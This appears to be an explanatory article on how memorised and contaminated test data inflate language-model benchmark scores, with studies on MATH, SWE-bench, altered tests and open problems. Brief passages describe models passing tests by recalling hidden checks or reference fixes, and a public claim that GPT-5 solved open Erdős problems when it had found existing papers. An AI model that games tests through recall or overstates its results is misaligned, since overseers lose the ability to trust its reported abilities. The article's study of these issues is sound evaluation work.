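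The results for language models are more mixed than those for images. The edit that removed most of OLMo 2 7B's recitation spared its logical reasoning but weakened its mathematics and factual recall. On one set of hard exam questions, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. The model recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the rarest type, which included the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%. These results suggest that arithmetic and recall of rare facts are more closely tied to recitation than logic is, at least in this model, though they do not show that it had memorised its sums.

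This study is in some tension with the one by Huang and colleagues, who concluded that recitation is too closely tied to general ability to remove cleanly. Merullo and colleagues removed most of it, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Some of the memory also remained, since the average length of the recited text rose from about 7 tokens to 13 when they shifted the starting point of the prompts. Both studies are evidence against the idea that all of a model's output depends on stored text in the same way.

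### Little recitation does not show competence

A low rate of recitation is not a sign of ability, though defenders of language models sometimes treat it as one. A program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about a 1 in 10²²⁵ chance of writing any particular 50-token passage, so it would practically never recite one, even if any of three trillion passages would count. It would also get a question with a one-token answer right only about once in 32,000 attempts. Likewise, OpenAI's 24 recitations in 20 million conversations do not show whether ChatGPT's other answers were right.

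Better models can recite more. Huang and colleagues took versions of two Pythia models saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps, and inserted the same new passages into the training that followed. The later versions, which were better at predicting text, memorised longer stretches. The larger model also memorised more than the smaller one, although it was trained on each passage 20 times and the smaller one 40 times. Normal passages were usually easier to memorise than the same tokens shuffled. A likely reason is that a model that already predicts English well has less to store for each new passage.

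A change in how much a model recites is also not enough to predict whether its new answers will become more or less accurate. When Merullo and colleagues removed memorised material, the image network became more accurate on new pictures, but the language model became worse at mathematics.

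## When the test questions were in the training data

When a model's stored answers cover a test better than they cover later questions, the usual cause is contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the training data. Contamination can spoil a model's score even if the model can recite very little of its training data. The test set of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, has 5,000 problems with worked solutions and comes to about 1.4 million tokens. A hundred copies would make up about 0.005% of a training set of three trillion tokens, yet a model that had memorised only those solutions could score 100%.

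### Why tests are more exposed than other text

Once a public test is online, people copy its questions and solutions into code repositories, tutorials and practice sets. Each copy makes a model more likely to recall the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports a web search for each of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the top five results contained both the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

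Developers also seek out training text that resembles tests. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched OLMo 2's training data for MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test. For 183 (53%) of the 346 problems long enough to check, a 15-word run from the middle of the problem appeared in the data, typically three times. The figure was only 8% in a large collection of general web text, so most of the copies were in material chosen for its mathematics.

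Some models have memorised many such problems. Anand cites an earlier study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. It completed almost none of the problems published after its training. GPT-J could complete about 1% of random passages from its training data. The gap between the two models is very large, although the tests differ in several ways and completing a question is not the same as answering it.

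Near-copies are even more common. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor. They counted a training example as a near-copy of a test question if learning to solve the example was enough to solve the question. They estimated that only about four training items in 10,000 were near-copies. But 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, had at least one, as did every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. Some MBPP problems, such as flattening a nested list, are so elementary that any large collection of code would contain them. Developers' filters for removing test questions mostly look for matching text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the near-copies.

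### How much recalled questions add to a score

Suppose a model recalls a share *c* of the questions on a test. It gets a share *m* of those right and a share *n* of the others. Its score *S* is then

*S* = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*n*

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (*S* − *cm*) / (1 − *c*)

Take a model that scores 80%, and assume that it gets every recalled question right, so that *m* is 100%.

| Share recalled (*c*) | Accuracy on the rest (*n*) | Overstatement (*S* − *n*) |
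|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 78% | 2 points |
| 50% | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 60% | 20 points |

The overstatement equals *c*(*m* − *n*), so it depends on both the model's ability and how much it recalls. If a model gets 95% of new questions right, recalling half the test adds only 2.5 points to its score.

Using *n* to predict accuracy on new questions assumes that the recalled questions are as hard as the rest, which may not be true. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a near-copy in the training data. If the recalled questions are easier, the remaining ones are harder than average, and *n* underestimates accuracy on new questions.

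A model might also have solved a recalled question without remembering it. The formula allows for this by assuming that the model would have solved a share *n* of the recalled questions that way. A harsher method marks every recalled question wrong, which lowers the 80% in the example to 70% or 30%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applied the harsher method to four large open models that had not yet had chatbot training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next problems in a programming test in their original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of them. Across 20 tests, marking such questions wrong lowered the scores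 of two models by about 1.5 points or less. ERNIE's score fell by 16.6 points, which moved it from first place to last.

The last column below shows ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not write out, calculated from the published figures by dividing its remaining marks by the number of remaining questions.

| Test | Questions written out with answers | Original score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the rest |
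|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100%, on six problems |

On GSM8K the harsh method suggests that the model can do almost nothing, while the formula suggests that recall added about five points. Neither figure is reliable. A model that has memorised 80% of a test, partly in order, has very probably trained on the other 20% too, so memory may also have raised the 86%. The formula needs questions that the model has not seen, and GSM8K may not contain any.

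### Training models on a known number of copies

Outsiders rarely know how many copies of a test were in the training data of a company's model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled this number in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by adding the copies themselves. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test and its solutions. Each model then generated solutions to the test problems, and a program checked whether the final answers were mathematically equivalent to the correct ones.

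Models that had seen up to 10 copies of the test questions solved almost none of them, about the same as models that had seen no copies. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The researchers then made two altered tests. One reworded each problem but kept its numbers and answer. The other kept each problem's structure but changed the numbers, and therefore the answer. Scores on both fell to the level of the uncontaminated models. In the reported results, which go up to 316 copies, no model got more than 0.04% of the altered problems right, or two in 5,000. Training on hundreds of copies of 5,000 worked solutions had taught these models no usable mathematics, and they almost never gave the memorized answer when a problem was reworded.

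Sampling at higher temperatures also revealed memorization. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies of the test questions, but it cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model reciting a solution it cannot derive cannot recover after sampling a wrong token.

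A longer solution gives the model more chances to depart from the memorized text. If it has a 0.99 probability of reproducing each token, it recites a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. For the largest model, with 316 copies in its training data, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

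In practice the penalty falls as a recitation goes on, because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues modelled the penalty at token *t* as *E* + *At*^(−*α*), where *E* is the level that the penalty falls towards, *A* sets the size of the early penalty and *α* sets how fast it shrinks. This gives three cases:

1. If *E* is clearly above zero, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length.
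2. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly.
3. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the penalties add up to a finite total, and the model can recite a solution of any length with a fixed probability. With *A* at 0.5 and *α* at 2, that probability is about 61%.

Raising the temperature lowers the effective value of *α*, so a model that recites long solutions reliably under greedy decoding can lose the ability under sampling.

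Further training weakened the recall as well. Here the researchers measured the penalty on the reference solutions, not the number of right answers. Training models for up to 16 times the standard length on fresh web text lowered the penalty for those that had seen few copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen many. Training on MATH's separate set of practice problems lowered the penalty for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had seen more. Yet the same practice lowered the penalty on renumbered problems in 14 of 17 cases, so by this measure a contaminated model can get worse at the test while it gets better at mathematics.

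### What such small models leave open

Even the largest of these models was tiny by current standards. Without contamination they could solve almost no MATH problems, so they could not work out the answers when the wording changed. A large model that has memorised a test may also be able to solve most of its problems. The drop to baseline shows how little recall alone helps on an altered test, but not how much of a capable model's score comes from recall.

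The figure of 100 copies may not apply to larger models either. A hundred copies of the MATH test make up about 2% of the tokens that the 344-million-weight model was trained on, but only 0.005% of a three-trillion-token training set. Large models need fewer repetitions to memorise a passage, which would lower the threshold, but they are trained on far more other text, which would raise it. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, and used a single test.

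An experiment on a larger model gave a different result. Spiesberger and colleagues further trained a seven-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 on either copies of half the questions in a test or near-copies they had generated. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves.

| Test | Extra training on | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles told as stories) | Copies or near-copies | About 20 points | About 20 points |
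| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | Copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Near-copies | 2 points | 7 points |

The model improved on questions it had not seen, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Part of what it learned may have come from the worked solutions in the extra training, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote. The gains mostly did not extend to other tests of similar skills. That comparison is weak for MuSR, because the model scored 28% on the related test, barely above the 24% expected from guessing.

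The formula assumes that contamination affects only the recalled questions, but here it also raised *n*. The higher *n* is still a fair estimate of how the model will do on new questions written to the same pattern. Most readers, however, take a MuSR score to measure performance on reasoning puzzles in general, and the higher *n* is a poor guide to that.

### SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent test to lose credibility because of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected from an older test in 2024. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it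 passes a set of hidden checks. The reports, the code and the human-written fixes are public.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they remembered. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. It could also see the reference fix, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced a reference fix or details of a task description for some tasks. In one case Gemini wrote out the fix with the exact line numbers. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so nobody can use the formula to correct the scores.

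Some of the examples are stronger than others. The lines that Claude quoted word for word were ones the fix deleted, so Claude could have learned them from the project's earlier published code. GPT-5.2 recalled a fix that adds two lines, and a good programmer might have guessed one of them from the hint in the prompt. However, guessing is unlikely to explain most of the results, because OpenAI found far fewer cases and no complete fix when it used the same method on SWE-bench Pro, the test it now recommends.

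The best evidence that recall affected scores is GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the hidden checks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, which it had evidently remembered from the release notes. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the test, so solving them added at most 6.2 percentage points to the model's score.

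A separate fault in the test made the tasks nearly impossible. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the checks required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the checks covered features that the task description never mentioned.

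These flaws lower scores, while contamination raises them. About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the test, are flawed. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the test would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. A model near that limit has few ways left to improve, and one of them is remembering the fixes.

### Whether a recited solution was needed

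A model that can recite a solution may also have been able to solve the task without recalling it. Showing that a success depended on recall requires evidence of what the model would have done without it. The `edit_only` task comes close to providing that evidence, because a model could hardly have guessed the parameter's name from the description. Even there, a programmer who had read Django's release notes would have had the same advantage. When a task's description is complete, a model's ability to recite the fix doesn't show whether it needed recall to succeed.

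A model can also store a solution without using it to answer the question. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, including one copy of the MATH test in the training data made most models better at predicting its solutions than the researchers estimated any amount of training without the test could. Yet even 10 copies hardly raised the number of right answers. In 2022 Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz had already distinguished between memorising test examples and exploiting them for a higher score.

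A model may have trained on test questions even if it cannot recite them. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen mathematics models. One was based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems. The two DeepSeek models showed distinctive recall of only 0.2% to 3.4% of the problems, depending on how much of each problem they were given. The further training may have removed the ability to recite the problems while leaving some of the benefit of having trained on them, though this comparison cannot confirm it.

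A model can also complete a question exactly without having seen it before. Anand gave seven models the first 80% of each problem from a 2026 mathematics competition, held after all the models had been released, and they completed 6.2% exactly. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to predict. When given only the first 60%, the models completed none exactly.

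### Altered tests as a check for recall

Researchers can alter a test to measure accuracy directly, without having to establish what a model can recite. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) argues that if a small edit changes the right answer, a model that relies on memory will tend to give the old one, while a model that works the answer out should adapt. By the same reasoning, if an edit changes only the wording, a model that works the answer out should still be right, but one that relies on memory may fail.

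In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, ran an early large comparison of this kind. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school mathematics problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost very little. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but the models kept most of their accuracy on problems they could not have seen.

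Rewording has given less clear results on large models. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by almost nine points, which suggests that the rewording changed more than how familiar the questions were. Reddy and Karmakar also hid one wrong option in each of 513 questions and asked the models to restore it. The models gave the exact wording 14% of the time on average, but without unseen questions for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this was guessing. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) made that comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three restored hidden options substantially less often on newly generated questions than on existing tests, although the researchers suspect that patterns in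 the new questions helped the models guess some options correctly.

Altered programming tasks have produced larger drops. MaxxBench, released in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from an existing test called DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests two recent models on both versions.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
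| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Such a drop could come from recall of the original tasks, from developers tuning a model to a particular style of task, or from alterations that made the tasks harder. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so recall of the original solutions cannot explain most of their success.

The same researchers also looked for signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro remembered the hidden checks of another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. While working normally, it stated rules that appeared only in those checks on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier Kimi model. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed all four vocal ranges that the checks required. A match like this could be a coincidence, since a musician would know the usual ranges. R40 Research had used a more direct test in an earlier report. When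 it edited a task's instructions to contradict one of the hidden rules, the model kept following the old rule.

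## Measuring accuracy on questions the model has not seen

When a model does worse on an altered test, it may be because the model can no longer recall the answers or because the questions are harder, and the scores alone don't show which. Testers can measure accuracy more directly by setting questions whose answers were never in the training data and counting how many the model gets right. They can write the questions after the model's training cutoff, keep them private, or generate new ones for each test. They can also set tasks whose answers anyone can check without an answer key, which lets them ask questions that nobody has answered yet.

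### Questions written after the training cutoff

A model cannot recall an answer that first appeared after its training data ended. OpenAI relied on this when it tested the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, while the company's previous model scored 78.5%. Because exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected such results, OpenAI built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

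*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies the same idea to research. Models read a collection of papers that ends in 2025 and propose new projects, and the benchmark measures how closely the proposals match what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

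A proposal that matches no paper can still be good if nobody pursued the idea. Experts therefore reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the worst reviews, so most of them were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked.

A model may have seen the answer to a question written after its training cutoff, or be able to find it. The author of a 2026 exam may reuse a problem from an old textbook, and a model with a search engine can look up an answer that someone published yesterday. Developers also sometimes train an existing model further on newer text, which moves its cutoff. A vulnerability from the summer of 2026 may be new to Astra but appear in its successor's training data, so testers have to keep writing new questions.

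### Private questions

Test-makers can also keep their questions off the web. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They published only about 20% of the tasks. OpenAI also argued for privately written tests when it dropped SWE-bench Verified. It cited its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, and acknowledged that this takes a lot of resources.

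AI companies can obtain test questions even if they are kept off the web. Anyone who tests a commercial model through the company's servers has to send the company the questions, which it could store. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, whose own models are tested on the exam, so readers have to trust Google to keep the hidden tasks out of its training data.

Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. Publishing a representative sample of the questions helps, and it also gives testers a way to detect leaks. If a later model does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, it has probably trained on the published ones.

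### Generated questions

Keeping a test secret matters less when a program can write a new one at any time. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes one such program, FLAME, which writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a chapter with the exercises removed. It first writes a worked solution in which each step applies a concept from the chapter, then writes a question that the solution answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The program sends faulty questions back for repair and discards those that keep failing.

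FLAME produced 1,854 questions from five textbooks for $515. Two experts then spent 118 hours solving samples of the questions to check the answer key for errors. FLAME ran the tests on twelve models.

| Subject | Questions | Wrong keys in a random sample | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 970 | 3 of 100 | 72% |
| Corporate finance | 685 | 0 of 80 | 68% |
| Personal finance | 199 | 0 of 22 | 50% |

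Earlier audits found wrong answer keys for about 5% of the questions in GSM8K and 6.5% in MMLU, both written by people. FLAME seems to have a lower error rate, though the samples are small. Finding no errors in 22 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%.

The experts also examined 88 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong according to the answer key. Faulty keys are most likely to appear among these questions, because a faulty key makes a right answer look wrong. Only two of the 88 keys were faulty, so nearly all of these failures were real mistakes.

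The models may well have been trained on the textbooks, but that doesn't spoil the test, since a student who has read the textbook still has to work out the answers. A bigger problem is that Gemini and Claude wrote and checked the questions and also took the tests. Claude may have rejected good questions that it could not follow, and the answer key may contain the same mistaken ideas that both models have. This could bias a comparison with other companies' models in either direction.

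### Answers that need no key

For some tasks, an examiner can check an answer without knowing a correct one in advance. If the task is to find three numbers in a long list that add up to zero, anyone can add the three numbers the model picks. Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original claim.

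Direct checking shows that an answer is right, but not that it is new. A model could write out a textbook proof in Lean from memory, and Lean would accept it. A model can't do this with an open problem, because there is no correct answer to recite.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of failing to lower either exponent, computer scientists hypothesized that no method can solve 3SUM with an exponent below 2 or shortest paths with one below 3. They then showed that many other problems must be hard if these two are.

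Both hypotheses are false. They ruled out any lower exponent, however close to the old one, but *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the central algorithm, and the two authors simplified, strengthened and extended it. The practical gain is negligible. For a million numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.01, so the new 3SUM algorithm would save about 1% of the steps even if it had no extra overhead.

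The argument runs as follows:

1. Known methods convert both problems into a question about a network whose links carry numbers, namely whether it contains a triangle whose three numbers add up to zero.
2. A further conversion turns this into multiplying two thin tables of numbers, one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*² entries, but only about *N*²/√*D* of them are needed.
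3. Each entry takes about *D* steps to compute separately, so computing the needed ones this way takes *N*²√*D* steps. Fast methods for the whole product take slightly more than *N*².
4. Claude's algorithm needs only about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps. It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

No text contained the answer, although most of the ingredients were in the literature and someone could call the result a patchwork. Much of the published work in this field assumed that no such algorithm existed, so a model that repeated what it had read would have given the wrong answer. Knowing the ingredients was not enough either, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

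Anthropic later used an internal model to check the main results, and every earlier result they depend on, in Lean. The Lean version covers the problems for whole numbers, but not the paper's additional results for real numbers. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) built on the work in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, which gives a different algorithm for 3SUM and extends the result to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms. An open problem can serve as this kind of test only until somebody solves it. Both papers are now public, so a future model could recite the solution.

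### Why such successes give no accuracy rate

The 3SUM result shows that a model can answer at least one hard question that nobody had answered before, but not how often a model can do this. Measuring accuracy also requires counting failures, and researchers seldom write papers about problems that a model failed to solve.

According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using Claude to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. For one of them, the employee asked Claude to verify and improve some constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem. Claude instead found an algorithm that undermined the constructions, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't report how many other problems the employee tried or how many sessions failed, so readers can't estimate Claude's success rate from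 their account.

To measure a success rate, researchers would have to fix a list of open problems in advance, give the model a set amount of time on each, and report every result. Even then, the rate would apply only to problems like those on the list. People tend to choose open problems that look interesting or within reach, so the list would not be a random sample.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

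The argument from open problems also depends on the problem really being open. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the announcement.

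The answers were correct, and finding them was useful because Bloom had missed them. But they were not evidence that GPT-5 could have solved the problems itself. An earlier training cutoff would not have prevented the mistake either, because the model could search for the papers while it worked.

A claim that a problem is unsolved needs checking, and the check is more convincing for some problems than for others. Few people may ever have looked for a solution to an obscure question on a list of hundreds. But a faster 3SUM algorithm would have overturned a hypothesis that a research field relied on, so specialists would very probably have noticed if one had been published.

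### How the score depends on the task and the marking

Kelly and colleagues begin *Humanity's First Exam* by saying that AI systems still fail at some tasks people find trivial, even though they have recently achieved feats such as a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

The best five of the 18 models that took the exam got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try. The exam groups its tasks into families of four close variants, and under a stricter rule, a model passes a family only if it gets every variant right every time. By that rule, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They succeeded on every family within four tries, so they could do all the tasks, but not reliably.

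Some drop is inevitable because a model has to answer correctly 16 times, four times on each of four variants. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The measured average is much higher, so the errors cluster on particular tasks. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks.

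Both figures probably underestimate how reliable models are on everyday simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial task only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, which would have excluded most easy questions.

Models do much worse at judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For each pair, the model being tested must pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

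Guessing would give 50% on average. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so these results give little evidence that any of the models can do the task.

A wrong answer on this test means disagreeing with an expert, and experts often disagree with one another. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the answer key 77% of the time. They took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores in a pair often came from different people. Agreement was higher, at 83%, on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Even a model with excellent judgment would probably score well below 100%, so 60% on this test cannot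 be compared with 60% on a mathematics test.

Exam accuracy may also be weak evidence of whether a model's work is good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capability.

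### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

A question the model has not seen can still be marked incorrectly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because models showed much less sign of recalling its tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit that found about 30% of the tasks broken. The company withdrew its recommendation.

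An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the test. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the test.

As in SWE-bench Verified, some of the hidden checks required details that the description did not mention. Some descriptions also described the wrong behaviour. In one task, the description showed a line of text starting with one space but the check required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail. Other checks tested so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

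These faults can push a score in either direction. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. The reported 80.3% is above both, so the best model must have passed some tasks the reviewers considered broken. Checks that test too little explain only part of this, since the agents found that fault in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4%. In the other cases, unless the reviewers were mistaken, the model met requirements that the description did not properly state. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution. The 80.3% score is therefore not the share of tasks the model can really do.

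### The margin of error on 200 new questions

New questions are expensive to write and check, so tests made of them tend to be short. Suppose a model gets 150 out of 200 new questions right, a score of 75%. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 69% and 81%. Halving the margin would take 800 questions.

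Suppose a model scores 75% on 200 new questions, with a margin of error of six points, and 80% on an old public test with thousands of questions. Recall might explain the five-point difference, but so might chance in which new questions were selected. A model that could only recite would do no better than guessing on the new questions, so 200 are enough to rule that out, but too few to measure a small amount of inflation from contamination.

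Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions. Suppose a second model gets 160 right. Treated as separate samples, the two scores differ by 5 points with a margin of about 8, which is inconclusive. But suppose the models gave equally good answers to 182 of the questions, the second model alone was right on 14, and the first alone was right on 4. Only those 18 questions distinguish the models, and the standard error of the difference is

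√(18 − 10²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.021

The margin falls to about 4 points, and the second model is probably better.

These calculations treat each question as independent. The 544 tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* form 136 families, and a model that fails one task is likely to fail others in the same family, so the exam is less informative than 544 unrelated tasks would be.

Adding questions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key. If 3% of the listed answers are wrong, as in FLAME's machine-learning sample, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%, whether the test has 200 questions or 20,000.
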